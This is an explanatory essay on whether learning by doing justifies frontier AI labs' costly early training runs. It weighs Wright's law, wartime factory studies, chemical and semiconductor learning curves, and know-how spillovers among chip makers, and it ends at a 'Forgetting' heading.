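# Learning by doing and the case for frontier AI labs' early compute spending

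## Why spend on training now if it will be cheaper next year?

Developers train a large AI model by running a program that adjusts the model's parameters, which are billions of numbers, until its outputs fit an enormous body of examples. Training compute is the amount of arithmetic this takes, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). Frontier labs, the developers whose models are among the most capable, buy more of it every year. The training compute used for the most compute-intensive models has grown about fivefold a year, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026).

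The compute needed to reach a given level of capability keeps falling. Estimates of how fast vary a great deal, but threefold a year is a common figure. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) gives the example of a model that took 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 processors to train in 2022 and, at that rate, would take only about 1,000 two years later. Similarly, a training run that costs $1 billion today would cost about $333 million next year and $111 million the year after. Chips are also getting cheaper. The research group Epoch AI estimates that a dollar buys 1.35 times as much computation each year, and the two trends together would reduce next year's cost to about $247 million. A lab that trains today pays about $750 million extra to have its model a year earlier.

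Part of the premium for training now buys ordinary commercial benefits, such as a year of sales. Another argument for paying it is that a lab learns to train efficiently by training models, and wouldn't learn this by waiting. Economists call this learning by doing, which means improvement that comes from carrying out an activity rather than from separate research or the passage of time.

The benefit of waiting for better hardware and algorithms limits how long a training run should last. *The longest training run* (Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2022) puts the limit at 14 to 15 months, because longer runs "will be outcompeted by runs that start later". Suppose a lab wants the best possible model by a fixed date and can't change a run's hardware or algorithms after it starts. Starting later gives the lab better hardware and algorithms but less time to train. If these improve at a combined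 continuous rate g, a run of length L achieves an amount of training proportional to L·e^(−gL), which is greatest when L = 1/g. With gains of 3x a year from algorithms and 1.35x from hardware, g is about 1.40 and the best length is 0.715 years, or 8.6 months, which is the median in Epoch AI's later update.

This calculation assumes that g doesn't depend on what the labs do, so efficiency improves over time regardless. Learning by doing contradicts that assumption, because it implies that if nobody trained a large model this year, training costs would fall less by next year, or not at all.

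### Measuring the discount

Algorithmic efficiency is the inverse of the training compute needed to reach a fixed capability, so halving the compute doubles the efficiency. Despite the name, it includes gains from better data as well as better algorithms, and Epoch AI suggested in February 2026 that data may account for most of the gain. Cheaper chips don't count because they lower the price of each operation without changing the number of operations needed.

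The usual measure of a single innovation is its compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which it cuts the training compute needed for the same performance. If a new method needs 10^24 FLOP to reach a result that used to take 2 × 10^24, its compute-equivalent gain is 2. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) separates innovations that depend on large amounts of compute from those that do not. An innovation is scale-dependent if its gain changes with the amount of training compute. As Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* explains, a lab may adopt one good method and then only train larger models. The method's advantage over its predecessor grows with every increase in size, which looks from outside like a stream of new inventions.

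Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the gain in algorithmic efficiency since some reference date. If the largest runs grow fivefold in a year and efficiency triples, effective compute grows fifteenfold. Frontier labs use the efficiency gains to train more capable models, rather than the same models for less money, and they raise their budgets as well.

Labs' spending on research and development compute covers final training runs, which produce released models, and experiments, which include trial runs, tests of new ideas and models that never reach the public. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates that final runs took 9.6% of the $5 billion OpenAI spent on this compute in 2024. At two much smaller Chinese companies, the shares were 22.6% (MiniMax, out of $141 million) and 12.3% (Z.ai, out of $216 million). Final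 runs probably accounted for a larger share of the operations performed than of the dollars spent, because experiments leave chips idle more often.

If OpenAI's ratio held for a $1 billion final run, the lab would also spend more than $9 billion on other research compute. That makes early spending harder to explain. A lab that waits may save on the final run and skip much of the exploration, because others will have found out what works by then. For this reason, Denain and Wu expected laggards to put a larger share of their compute into final runs. MiniMax fits that expectation but Z.ai does not, and three companies are too few to settle the question. The figures also don't separate out large-scale practice, because "experiments" covers everything from tiny tests to near-full-size rehearsals.

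### Who says that labs must practise at scale?

The learning-by-doing defence has a strong form and a weak one. In the strong form, labs can learn to train more efficiently only through large-scale practice. A lab that skips the big runs will not learn to make them cheaper, and if every lab waits, better methods will not lower the price of training at all. In the weak form, big runs bring the efficiency gains sooner or make them more dependable, but small experiments and published research would deliver many of them anyway. An industry that waits would then still save money from better methods, but the savings would be smaller or come later, and the strength of the defence depends on how much smaller or later.

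Sholto Douglas, then on Google's Gemini team, came close to the strong form of the argument on the Dwarkesh Podcast in March 2024. The host, Dwarkesh Patel, had asked why labs do not shift compute from full-size models to experiments, given that a shortage of compute holds research back. Douglas replied that labs still need to train big models partly because "you get information there that you don't get otherwise". He worried that a team that refined its methods only in small runs might collect changes that work in those runs but fail in large ones, and find that it had "gone off the path to actually eventually scale".

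Douglas's remark is narrower in context than it sounds. He was describing big runs as a check on research done elsewhere, and a few minutes earlier he had said that the best researchers stand out for how fast they can try experiments at smaller scales. He also guessed that Gemini's progress would be perhaps five times faster with ten times the compute. But Patel had asked about compute for experiments, so the guess is evidence that research needs more compute, not that labs need practice on giant models.

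Tamay Besiroglu, a co-founder of Epoch AI, had helped develop the case against long training runs. In April 2025, also on the Dwarkesh Podcast, he argued that growth in hardware is very important for progress in algorithms. He said conventional software has become about 30% more efficient a year, roughly in step with hardware, and progress in AI algorithms sped up just when developers began to scale up compute. He also said that new algorithms tend to come from "GPU-rich labs", and that several of the most important made better use of hardware, such as the Transformer, the network design behind today's language models.

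Patel objected that two things can rise together without one causing the other, and that OpenAI had once beaten Google DeepMind with much less compute. He also mentioned a survey by the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, in which AI researchers guessed that with a thirtieth of their compute they would still make a third of their usual progress. Ege Erdil, the other guest, made the good point that a researcher who imagines losing compute imagines everyone else keeping theirs, and could still use the discoveries others make with it. That is a reason to discount the researchers' guesses, but Besiroglu's side has no direct evidence either, because nobody has tested what happens when a whole industry loses its compute.

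A commenter on the LessWrong post *Revisiting algorithmic progress* put the link between compute and algorithms most bluntly: "Once compute stagnates, so too will 'algorithmic' progress". The commenter argued that algorithmic progress is only compute in disguise, because discoveries come from a great deal of trial and error, all of which uses compute. Another participant replied that researchers do this trial and error in many small runs. If so, the comment could be entirely correct without giving any lab a reason to train a $1 billion model.

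None of these people quite defends the strong form. It is better to treat it as a limiting case, which is useful because it would settle a lot if it were true.

OpenAI's staff have been more concrete about what a very large run teaches. Lockwood's *GPT 4.5* collects remarks from a company talk about training that model. Amin Tootoonchian, the chief system architect, said that the team could not have reused the software behind GPT-4 unchanged. The run needed more chips than any one cluster held, so the engineers had to spread it over several. The team did "very large de-risking runs" beforehand. One fault caused a crash only once in every hundred or thousand steps, which made it tempting to ignore.

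Developers clearly learn lessons like these by training at large scale, but it is less clear that the lessons help them train with less compute. Keeping a run going across several clusters saves time and money without reducing the number of operations the model needs. A developer who waits until the same capability takes a third of the compute may also be able to fit the run into one cluster and avoid the problem.

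In an early study of training efficiency, OpenAI itself described the opposite route, in which the discovery comes before the large training run. According to the study, academic institutions often make notable progress with small amounts of compute, and the models that train most efficiently are "promising candidates for scaling up".

### Wright's law

Outside AI, the idea has a formula. In 1936 the engineer T. Wright noticed that every doubling of the total number of aircraft built cut the labour per aircraft by the same fraction, as Novikov (2026), in *Learning Curves in Natural and Artificial Systems*, recounts. The pattern is now known as the experience curve, or Wright's law:

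C(X) = a · X^(−b)

Here X is cumulative output, C(X) is the cost of the latest unit, a is the cost of the first unit, and b sets how steeply costs fall. Doubling X multiplies the cost by 2^(−b), so the percentage saved per doubling is 1 − 2^(−b). Economists call this percentage the learning rate. (Machine-learning engineers use the same words for a setting that controls how far a model's parameters move at each training step. The two have nothing to do with each other.)

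If b = 0.32, then 2^(−0.32) is about 0.80 and the learning rate is about 20%. If the first unit costs $100, the second costs $80, the fourth $64 and the eighth $51. Costs fall quickly at first because the early doublings require few units. A tenfold fall in cost would take about 1,300 times the initial output.

Applying Wright's curve to AI requires choosing a unit, which is awkward because a lab seldom trains the same model twice, whereas an aircraft factory builds the same aircraft repeatedly. The nearest thing to unit cost is the training compute needed to reach a fixed capability. Cumulative output could be the number of large runs or all the compute a lab has ever used, and the two would give different curves. Novikov likens Wright's curve to AI scaling laws, which describe how a model's error falls as it gets more data and compute. The curves have similar shapes, but scaling laws describe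 how a model learns within a run, while the case for early spending rests on what the lab learns from one run to the next.

A falling cost curve does not by itself show that anyone learned by doing. Novikov warns that different mechanisms can produce curves that look the same, and at least three things besides learning lower costs.

Research can lower a firm's costs even if the firm produces nothing while doing it. If output happens to grow in the same years that costs fall, the savings can be mistaken for learning by doing. In AI, research and practice are hard to separate because a trial run is both. But the case for early spending depends on practice yielding gains beyond what the same money would have found in small experiments.

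Economies of scale depend on how much a firm produces now, while learning depends on how much it has produced so far. A factory that doubles its yearly output spreads the cost of its machines over more units, but loses that saving if output halves again. It keeps what it learned, at least until people leave or forget. Scale-dependent innovations are closer to economies of scale, because the gain comes from the size of the current training run, and a newcomer with an equally large run could get it too.

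Costs also fall with time, because even a lab that did nothing would benefit from some of the ideas that come from universities and other firms. In AI, the effect of time is especially hard to separate from the effect of experience. Training compute is growing fivefold a year, so cumulative compute grows at a nearly steady rate, and a chart of costs against cumulative compute will look much like a chart of costs against time.

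### Four links

For learning by doing to justify the $1 billion run, four things have to be true.

1. Practice causes the efficiency gains. If they come from separate research or from other people's ideas, the lab could have them without the run.
2. The practice has to be large. If a hundred small runs teach as much as one enormous run, the lab should do the small ones and wait with the rest.
3. The lab that practises keeps enough of what it learns. Know-how gained by one firm that lowers another firm's costs is a spillover, and it can travel through publications, departing staff or the released model itself.
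4. What the lab keeps is worth more than waiting would save. On algorithmic gains alone, a year's wait saves $667 million, to set against the know-how and whatever the lab would have earned in the meantime.

The strong form of the claim covers only the first two. It could be true of the industry and still be a poor reason for any particular lab to spend first, since each would rather learn from training that a rival paid for.

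How much a lab saves by waiting also depends on spillovers. The threefold yearly fall describes the field as a whole, and a lab that waits a year benefits only if the know-how reaches it or it makes the discoveries on its own. Suppose all the gains come from big runs and none leak. Next year, the run still costs the lab that waited $1 billion, apart from any savings from cheaper chips, while the lab that went first can get the same result for $333 million. If everything leaks, both labs pay $333 million next year, but the one that went first has already spent $1 billion.

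## Does practice itself lower costs in other industries?

Wright based his curve on very few aircraft. As director of engineering at the Curtiss-Wright Corporation, he plotted the cost of each aeroplane against its place in the production sequence. *Learning by New Experiences*, Mishina's study of the Boeing plant that built the B-17 bomber, reports that one of Wright's series covered fewer than 150 aircraft and another fewer than 40.

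The curve has since fitted data from shipbuilding, machine tools, specialty chemicals and semiconductors. But a good fit doesn't establish that practice causes the savings, and Wright never credited practice alone. He wrote that workers became more proficient, but also that design changes interrupted them less often, each hour of machine set-up served more aircraft, and better tooling let the firm use less skilled labour. Mishina observes that these reasons closely match Adam Smith's explanation of why ten workers who divide the labour in a pin factory make far more pins than ten people working alone. Division of labour is a source of economies of scale.

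The question is easier to answer for individual people. Psychologists have found similar curves for tasks such as reading inverted text, and because they control how much each person practises, they know that practice causes the improvement. Economists can't control how much an industry produces, so they have to rely on historical data on output and costs. In most industries, that data makes it hard to tell whether practice itself lowered costs.

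### Experience and the calendar

Cumulative output and time usually rise together, so it is hard to separate their effects on cost. Let x be the logarithm of cumulative output and y the logarithm of unit cost. Wright's law is then a straight line, y = y₀ − b·x. If cumulative output grows at a steady continuous rate r, x rises by r and y falls by b·r every year. If costs instead simply fell with time, the line would be y = y₀ − m·t. When m = b·r, both equations give the same yearly fall in y.

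Suppose an industry's cumulative output doubles every two years while its unit cost falls by 10.6% a year. One economist fits Wright's law and reports that cost falls 20% with each doubling of output. Another fits a time trend and reports an annual decline of 10.6%. No test on those data can show which is right. Their forecasts differ only if output leaves its trend, which is the case that matters to an AI lab deciding whether to wait. If every factory closed for two years, Wright's law would predict no fall in cost, while the time trend would predict the usual 20%.

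Sahal pointed out the equivalence in 1979. Lafond, Bailey and colleagues showed in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) that it also holds up in noisy data on 51 products and technologies. They fitted both models to six years of data at a time, then forecast later costs that they already knew. Wright's law did about as well as the time trend, even though they gave it the true figures for later output. An earlier comparison by Alberth had found Wright's law far superior. The two models performed similarly in the 2017 study because cumulative output is a running total, which tends to grow smoothly even when yearly output doesn't.

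Experience does not always grow at a steady rate over time. Magee and colleagues found in 2016 that costs kept falling exponentially in fields where experience had not grown exponentially, which suggests that costs fall with time rather than with experience. However, they measured experience by the number of patents a field produced each year, which is a poor measure of practice.

Prices create a further problem. When costs fall, prices usually fall too, buyers want more, and firms produce more. Cumulative output then rises because costs fell, which is the reverse of learning by doing. Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer (2020), in *Can stimulating demand drive costs down?*, explain this with a model by the economist William Nordhaus, in which unit cost C depends on both cumulative output X and time t:

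C = k · X^(−b) · e^(−mt)

Here k is a constant, b measures the true effect of experience, and m is the rate at which costs would fall anyway. Demand Q depends on cost and has some growth of its own:

Q = D · C^(−ε) · e^(dt)

D is another constant, ε is the percentage by which demand rises when cost falls by 1%, and d is the growth in demand that has nothing to do with cost. If output grows steadily, X and Q grow at the same rate, and solving the two equations gives the slope that an economist would find by plotting log cost against log experience:

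slope = −(m + b·d) / (m·ε + d)

This equals −b, the true effect, only if m is zero. Suppose instead that nobody learns from production (b = 0), costs fall at 10% a year because of discoveries made elsewhere, each 1% fall in cost raises demand by 2%, and demand doesn't otherwise grow. Output then grows at 20% a year and the slope is −0.1/0.2, or −0.5. The economist would report a learning rate of 29% when the true rate is zero.

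### American factories in the Second World War

Separating the effect of experience on costs from the effect of time requires an industry whose output rose and fell for reasons unrelated to cost. Lafond and colleagues found the best available case in American military production during the Second World War. Orders depended mostly on events at the front, and a War Department board said in 1943 that "a war cannot be run like an industry". Output rose steeply, levelled off and then fell, so it didn't follow the smooth exponential path that makes most industries unsuitable for this test.

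Ford's M-20 armoured car helps separate the effect of practice from that of scale. Ford began making it in May 1943 and reached a peak of 400 a month that September. By the following spring output had dropped dramatically, and it never returned to the peak. The labour needed for each car nevertheless fell more or less continuously. Scale can't explain the fall after the peak, because monthly output was shrinking. Growing cumulative output and the passage of time may both have contributed, but we can't tell from one product how much each did.

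The study therefore pooled three sets of data: 152 monthly series of labour hours for aircraft, ships and vehicles; early and late unit costs for 523 military products; and price indices for contracts across the War Department. The correlations between time, output and cumulative output ranged from 47% to 86%, which is still high but lower than in earlier work on the chemical industry, where they all exceeded 90%. The table converts the main estimates into learning rates.

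| Wartime data | Learning rate, ignoring time | Learning rate, allowing for a time trend | Share of the fall due to time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labour hours per unit | 16% | 14% | 33% |
| Unit costs | 7% | 4% | 60% |
| Contract prices | 12% | 7% | 54% |

Lafond and colleagues conclude that experience and time mattered about equally, and that current output made almost no difference after allowing for both. Costs fell faster where cumulative output grew faster, even after allowing for a general trend, which is the best evidence that Wright's law reflects more than the passage of time.

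The contract prices are the weakest part of the evidence. When the researchers allowed each branch of the War Department its own time trend, the effect of experience disappeared, although the estimates were too imprecise to rule out the original figure. The results also depend on assumptions about firms' experience before the war, which nobody recorded for most products. For aircraft, the study assumed that each model began with experience worth a fifth of its wartime output, because American firms had built about 60,000 planes before the war and 300,000 during it. Other assumptions tended to attribute more of the fall in costs to time, but that share stayed below about 70% unless the assumptions became implausible.

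A bigger difficulty for the learning-by-doing defence is that "experience" in this study covers anything that grew along with a product's cumulative output, including research. The researchers had no monthly figures on research spending for each product, and they say they can't separate the effect of research from that of learning on the job. So the half of the cost reduction that they assign to experience is closer to an upper limit on the effect of practice than an estimate of it.

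### Machines, orders and practice

New machinery may also explain falling costs. During the Second World War, American yards built large numbers of standard cargo vessels called Liberty ships, and the labour needed for each one fell sharply. In 1965 Rapping attributed the fall to learning by workers and organisations, and the Liberty ships became a classic case of learning by doing. Thompson later collected better data on the yards' equipment. Lafond and colleagues summarise his 2001 paper as finding that earlier work had greatly overestimated the learning, and that labour productivity rose mostly because the yards had more capital.

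Shipyards also differed in ways that output and equipment don't explain. Searle reported in 1945 that the rate of improvement varied more between yards than between types of ship within a yard, which suggests that management mattered a good deal.

The B-17 figures show an even larger improvement than those for the ships. The five bombers that Boeing's Seattle plant delivered in September 1941 took an average of 142,837 hours of direct labour each. By August 1944 the average was 15,316. A simple regression gives a learning rate of 27.9%, and Mishina remarks that this is where analysis usually ends and speculation begins. The price the government paid per aircraft fell much less, from $242,200 to $144,824, because materials made up most of the cost. The fall in labour hours is a useful measure of learning at a plant, but it overstates the customer's savings.

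Boeing's experience also contradicts Ford's. When the plant cut back its output of B-17s, productivity got worse, and the bombers delivered in December 1944 took 21,357 hours each. If the savings came from cumulative output, the hours should have kept falling. But the plant was switching to a new bomber, the B-29, during those months, which may have taken people and attention away from the B-17. Mishina rejected cumulative output as the source of the savings, but Lafond and colleagues found that this result did not generalise to their much larger collection of products.

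*Learning by Necessity* (Ilzetzki 2023) is the most careful attempt to get around reverse causation in these factories. It uses monthly records from 61 aircraft plants, which made 83 models on 204 production lines, where a line is one model at one plant. Ilzetzki first showed that the usual method is flawed because lines with more cumulative output had already been more productive over the previous twelve months. The military gave orders to plants that it expected to deliver, so high productivity led to experience at least as much as experience led to productivity.

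To find orders that didn't depend on a plant's own performance, Ilzetzki divided aircraft into six types, such as bombers, fighters and trainers. Generals might prefer one bomber plant to another because it was more efficient, but how many bombers or trainers they wanted depended on how the war was going. He therefore predicted each line's orders from the national output of all other lines making the same type. A fighter plant would get more work when the military decided bombers needed escorts, whether or not the plant had improved.

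An extra 1% of demand raised aircraft output per hour of labour by about a third of a percent within a year. Taken at face value, this estimate implies that doubling demand would cut the hours per aircraft by about 21%, which is close to Wright's figure. The gain was similar when Ilzetzki counted capital as well as labour, and controlling for investment in equipment hardly changed it. Extra machines therefore don't explain this gain, though they may explain most of the gain in the shipyards.

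But the gain was a response to current demand, and it is much less clear that accumulated practice helped. When Ilzetzki estimated the effect of cumulative output while holding current output constant, he found that it faded very quickly. He doesn't think this refutes learning by doing, because current and cumulative output are hard to separate and his method is better suited to studying current demand. Plants might also have learned and then forgotten, a possibility that bears on how long a lab's know-how lasts.

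The two best wartime studies disagree about the role of scale. Lafond and colleagues find a lasting effect of cumulative output and almost none from current output, while Ilzetzki finds roughly the opposite. Ilzetzki better accounts for the government's habit of favouring efficient plants, but Lafond and colleagues cover many more products and make good use of the months when output fell. We can be more confident that large orders raised factories' productivity than that accumulated production did. The difference matters for a lab considering whether to wait, because waiting would mean missing the accumulated practice but not the benefits of scale.

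### What people did to lower costs

You can't tell from cumulative output how a factory improved. Studies that looked inside firms found a lot of deliberate effort, although the phrase "learning by doing" suggests that people get better at a job simply by repeating it.

Sinclair, Klepper and Cohen (2000), in *What's Experience Got to Do With It?*, examined 221 specialty chemicals made by one Fortune 500 company. They estimated an ordinary learning curve for each product, then used the company's records and conversations with its staff to find out why some curves were steeper. The products with the strongest link between cost and experience were those on which the company had run specific projects, especially research into better production processes. For the most part, production experience had neither prompted nor informed that research.

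Costs followed cumulative output because the company expected to sell more of the products it had already made in large amounts, and a cheaper process saves more money when there is more to produce. Suppose a research project costs $100,000 and would save $1 a kilogram. It would pay for itself in six months on a product that sells 200,000 kilograms a year, but would take 50 years on one that sells 2,000. The company will choose the popular product, and the fall in that product's cost will look like learning from production.

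This finding is probably the strongest evidence against a simple reading of Wright's law. It comes from only one company, and making a known chemical may teach less than making something nobody has made before. But it means a steep experience curve can exist even when experience contributes very little. Funk and Magee similarly found that technologies improve significantly during research, before commercial production begins, when there is little production experience to learn from.

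Practice plays a larger role in semiconductor manufacturing. In *Process Innovation and Learning by Doing in Semiconductor Manufacturing*, Hatch and Mowery (1998) studied improvements in yield, the proportion of chips that work. They also found that the learning curve came from deliberate work to raise yields and lower costs, rather than as an incidental result of making more chips. But some of what engineers learned was specific to the plant where they had developed the process, and the firm lost some of that knowledge when it moved the process to a manufacturing plant.

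Firms lost less when they had dedicated facilities for developing processes, kept development close to manufacturing, and used the same equipment in both places. Appleyard, Hatch and Mowery likewise argue in *Managing the Development and Transfer of Process Technologies* (2001) that a new process succeeds when a firm can reproduce complex routines that its engineers worked out elsewhere. Introducing any new process also took scarce engineers away from improving existing ones, because they had to debug it.

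The chemical and semiconductor studies both found that people lowered costs deliberately, but they differ on whether those people needed production experience to learn how. Chemical researchers could usually do without it. A semiconductor process that worked in development still had to be made to work in the plant, and some of the necessary knowledge was available only there. The case for large AI training runs depends on how much AI resembles semiconductors in this respect.

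The aircraft plants relied heavily on methods that other industries already used. Before the war, their workers built aircraft more or less by hand, to each customer's specifications. Car makers had used mass production for decades, but aircraft firms thought it unsuitable for a machine with hundreds of thousands of parts, and it was too expensive for the small numbers they sold. When the government ordered aircraft in huge numbers, the firms standardised parts, rearranged their machines into production lines and hired managers from the car industry.

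Ilzetzki found that higher demand raised productivity most in plants that were already close to capacity. In plants that had used their equipment for more hours a week at the start of the war, the same increase in demand raised labour productivity by 60% more than in plants that had used it less, and the gain was twice as large when he counted capital too. He calls this "learning by necessity". A plant with spare capacity can meet a new order by adding a shift, but one already at full capacity has to find a better way to work. The busier plants moved about 10% of their production hours to outside suppliers within six months of a rise in demand, and did more to limit absenteeism.

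Money was probably not the main motive. Most contracts repaid the manufacturer's costs and added a fixed fee for each aircraft, so a firm gained little directly by making an aircraft more cheaply, though it did gain by delivering more of them. The explanation from the chemical company therefore doesn't fit the aircraft plants well, although in both cases a large expected output gave people a reason to look for improvements.

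### How much a training run resembles a factory

A frontier lab does only a few very large runs, which limits how far it could move down a curve like Wright's. Going from four runs to eight is one doubling. At the learning rate Lafond and colleagues found for wartime labour hours, that would lower the compute needed for a fixed capability by 14%, whereas the common estimate for AI is a fall of about 67% every year.

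Learning by doing could explain more of the progress if experience is measured by cumulative compute instead of the number of runs. Cumulative compute grows about fivefold a year, or 2.3 doublings. A 14% learning rate would then produce an annual fall of about 30%, and Wright's 20% would produce about 40%. Explaining the whole threefold improvement would require a learning rate of about 38%, well above even the 28% from the simple regression for the B-17. AI labs may learn faster than aircraft plants did, so practice could still explain all the progress, but only with an unusually steep learning curve.

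The product also changes with every run. Wartime firms could learn so much from repetition partly because they stopped changing the design. Boeing built only 134 B-17s before it settled on the basic design, then built 6,847 more with fairly small changes. Aircraft plants generally made standard models, which the military then altered at separate centres. Lafond and colleagues warn that this limits how far their results apply to technologies that go through successive designs. A frontier lab is closer to Boeing when it was building those first 134 bombers and each new version still went beyond the limits of the last.

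Cost curves are hard to interpret when the product keeps changing. *The cost-quantity relations and the diverse patterns* reports that quite a few products made by Indian manufacturers became more expensive as cumulative output rose. One explanation is that research went into making the products better instead of cheaper. Frontier labs' spending likewise rises even as the cost of matching last year's model falls.

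Semiconductor manufacturing offers the closest parallel to the claim that labs must practise at scale. Researchers develop a training method in small runs and then have to make it work in a very large one, much as engineers move a process from a development plant to a factory. Sholto Douglas's worry about changes that succeed only in small runs concerns this step. Chip firms responded to the problem by making their development plants as much like their factories as they could. A lab might likewise reduce its need for very large runs by choosing small experiments that predict the results of large ones well.

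In other ways AI development looks like the chemical company. Denain and Wu estimate that most of OpenAI's spending on research and development compute went to experiments, not final training runs. The incentive to find savings is similar too. A method that saves 20% of the compute is worth $200 million to a lab planning a $1 billion run, but $20,000 to a group planning a $100,000 one. The large lab has more reason to look for such methods, so its efficiency will improve along with its spending even if it makes every discovery in small experiments. Because the incentive comes from the planned run, the lab could do the research first and train later.

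The evidence from aircraft suggests one reason a lab that postpones its next big run might search less hard for better methods while it waits. Plants improved most when they had urgent orders and too little capacity to fill them, and a lab that is waiting is under less of that pressure. But a lab can also relieve the pressure by spending more, because extra chips let it train a larger model without finding a better method.

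## Do firms keep what they learn from practice?

A firm that lowers its costs through practice gains little if its rivals learn just as much from that practice, if it soon forgets what it learned, or if its next product needs different know-how. Memory chips are a good test case because many firms made nearly identical chips and a new generation arrived every few years.

### Seven generations of memory chips

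Irwin and Klenow (1994), in *Learning-by-Doing Spillovers in the Semiconductor Industry*, studied dynamic random access memory (DRAM), the chips that hold a computer's working data. Manufacturers of a new chip may throw away as much as 90% of their early output because of defects. Engineers use each production run to adjust the process, and the failure rate can fall below 10%.

The study uses quarterly sales figures for 32 firms that sold DRAM on the open market between 1974 and 1992. It covers seven generations of chips, from those that stored about 4,000 bits (4K) to those that stored about 16 million (16M). One generation came in two versions, so the study has eight products, each made by an average of 18 firms.

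Irwin and Klenow had no data on the firms' costs, so they inferred them from prices and market shares. They assumed that every firm sells at the same price and chooses its output while taking its rivals' output as given. A firm with a large market share has good reason to hold back, because extra chips lower the price of everything it sells. If it sells a lot anyway, its costs must be low:

c = p · (1 − s/1.8)

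Here p is the market price, s is the firm's market share, and 1.8 is the percentage by which demand rises when the price falls by 1%. If a chip sells for $10, a firm with 18% of the market must have a cost, c, of $9, and a firm with 36% must have a cost of $8. This cost is what the firm spends on making one more chip minus the future savings it expects from the extra experience, so a firm may sensibly sell a new chip for less than it currently costs to make.

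They then let each firm learn from other firms' production as well as its own:

E = Q + α·D + γ·F

E is the firm's experience, Q is its own cumulative output, D is the cumulative output of other firms in the same country, and F is the cumulative output of foreign firms. If α and γ are both zero, a firm learns only from its own chips. If both are one, it learns equally from every chip made in the world.

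The learning rate averaged 20% when E replaced cumulative output in Wright's law. The average values of α and γ were 0.28 and 0.32, so a firm learned about three times as much from making a chip as it did when a rival made one. Know-how spread between countries as easily as within them. For all eight products, Irwin and Klenow could reject both the hypothesis that no know-how spreads between firms and the hypothesis that all of it spreads, but only within a country.

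The result for foreign firms is surprising because, according to Silicon Valley lore, know-how spread when engineers talked to each other and changed jobs. If that were the main route, know-how should have leaked more within countries than between them. Joint ventures may also have spread know-how, but the data were too imprecise to show whether partners learned more from each other than from outsiders. The study measures how much know-how leaked but doesn't establish how it happened.

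The estimates also depend a good deal on the model. If the price elasticity of demand is 1.4 instead of 1.8, α and γ fall to about 0.2, and if it is 2.2, they rise to between 0.35 and 0.40. Allowing for a time trend barely changes the average learning rate, but it cuts the rate for the 1M chip from 18% to 1%. Irwin and Klenow had no data on research that firms did after production began, so some of the apparent learning from a firm's own output may come from its research.

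### Why three to one doesn't mean three quarters

The three-to-one ratio compares what a firm learns from making one more chip with what it learns when a rival makes one more. A firm's rivals together may make far more chips than it does, so the ratio does not mean that a firm keeps three quarters of what it learns.

Suppose a firm and its five rivals have each made 100 chips, and each firm learns 0.3 times as much from a rival's chip as from its own. The firm's experience is then 100 + 0.3 × 500, or 250, and 40% of that comes from its own production. The next chip it makes adds 1 to its own experience and 0.3 to each rival's, so the firm keeps 40% of the industry's total gain of 2.5. With 17 equal rivals, about the average for DRAM, it would keep 16%.

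If the firm had made nothing while its rivals made their 500 chips, it would still have 150 of the 250 units of experience it would have had by making chips too. At a learning rate of 20%, its next chip would cost about 18% more as a result, which could be ruinous in a business with thin margins.

A firm has a much bigger advantage when it is the only one producing. If it has made 100 chips and nobody else has made any, each rival gains 30 units of experience from those chips and has costs 47% higher. Practice gives a firm the largest lead when few others are practising, and a frontier lab training the largest model yet is closer to that situation than the eighteenth maker of a memory chip was.

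### What the next generation reuses

Chip firms once hoped that a lead in one generation of DRAM would give them a lead in the next. To test this, Irwin and Klenow added each firm's experience with the previous generation to their formula. They found a clear and sizeable benefit in only two of seven cases. A unit of experience with 4K chips was worth 0.36 of a unit of experience with 16K chips, and a unit with 256K chips was worth 0.13 of a unit with 1M chips. In four of the other cases the benefit was practically zero, and in the fifth the estimate was too uncertain to tell.

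The turnover of firms fits this result. Seven firms that had never made DRAM entered the market with the 64K chip, while five others left. Only four of the 32 firms sold all seven generations. One explanation, from an earlier study of Japanese chip makers, is that each chip needs its own fabrication process and its own photomasks, the stencils for printing circuits. Much of the improvement in yield comes from improving the masks, which are useless for the next chip.

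Gruber (1998), in *Learning by Doing and Spillovers*, came to a different conclusion about EPROMs, memory chips that keep their data without power. Know-how carried over between generations throughout the industry, which could explain why Intel led it for so long. Firms learned mainly from their own production, but they also learned a significant amount from rivals. As with DRAM, it didn't seem to matter much whether those rivals were domestic or foreign. Because even two kinds of memory chip differ this much, it would be rash to assume that AI resembles either one.

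The industry has since divided into firms that design chips, such as Nvidia, and factories called foundries that make chips for them. *Industrial Policy in the Global Semiconductor Sector* (Goldberg, Juhász and colleagues, 2024) studies foundries using about 17,000 survey responses from their customers, covering 2004 to 2019. The survey recorded each foundry's country but not its name, so the paper treats each country as a single firm. That works well for Taiwan, where one company, TSMC, dominates.

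Assuming that a foundry learns only from its own output of the same technology gives an estimated learning rate of 4.5%. The estimate rises to 12.4% if foundries also learn from their other technologies, and to 22.3% if they learn from foreign foundries as well. The estimates differ because of how prices moved when new producers entered. China started making 90-nanometre chips later than Taiwan and Japan and entered at a much lower price, which then fell more slowly than theirs had. If China learned only from its own output, that slow fall implies that it hardly learned at all. But the price would also have fallen slowly if China began with much of the leaders' know-how, because it would already have been far along the learning curve, where further savings come slowly.

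The researchers couldn't rule out that Chinese foundries instead entered at low prices because of early subsidies. But they found the same pattern in every follower country for another group of chips, so Chinese subsidies can't be the whole explanation.

Goldberg and colleagues estimate that a foundry learns about seven times as much from its own output as from the same amount of foreign output. But foreign output of a given technology is often more than seven times a single foundry's, so, as in the example with five rivals, foundries probably learn more in total from foreign production than from their own. Experience with a different technology is worth only about 18% as much as experience with the same one.

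Leading firms pay to gain experience, and followers then get some of it for free. According to the model, Taiwan's foundries would typically have charged about 9% more if they had ignored the value of future learning. They gave up 8.6 percentage points of profit margin to sell more chips and learn faster.

However, followers can't count on getting this know-how, because firms and governments can cut off many of the routes by which it spreads. Goldberg and colleagues suggest that these include licences, foreign investment, joint research and hiring engineers. Know-how may also spread through companies that deal with several foundries, including customers and equipment suppliers such as ASML, the Dutch maker of machines that print circuits. The researchers found no country other than the United States that had built a chip industry without substantial foreign technology, and they think China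 has struggled to reach the frontier partly because it had less access than America's allies. They also caution that some of what they measure may be general progress, such as better machines, rather than know-how from production.

### Forgetting

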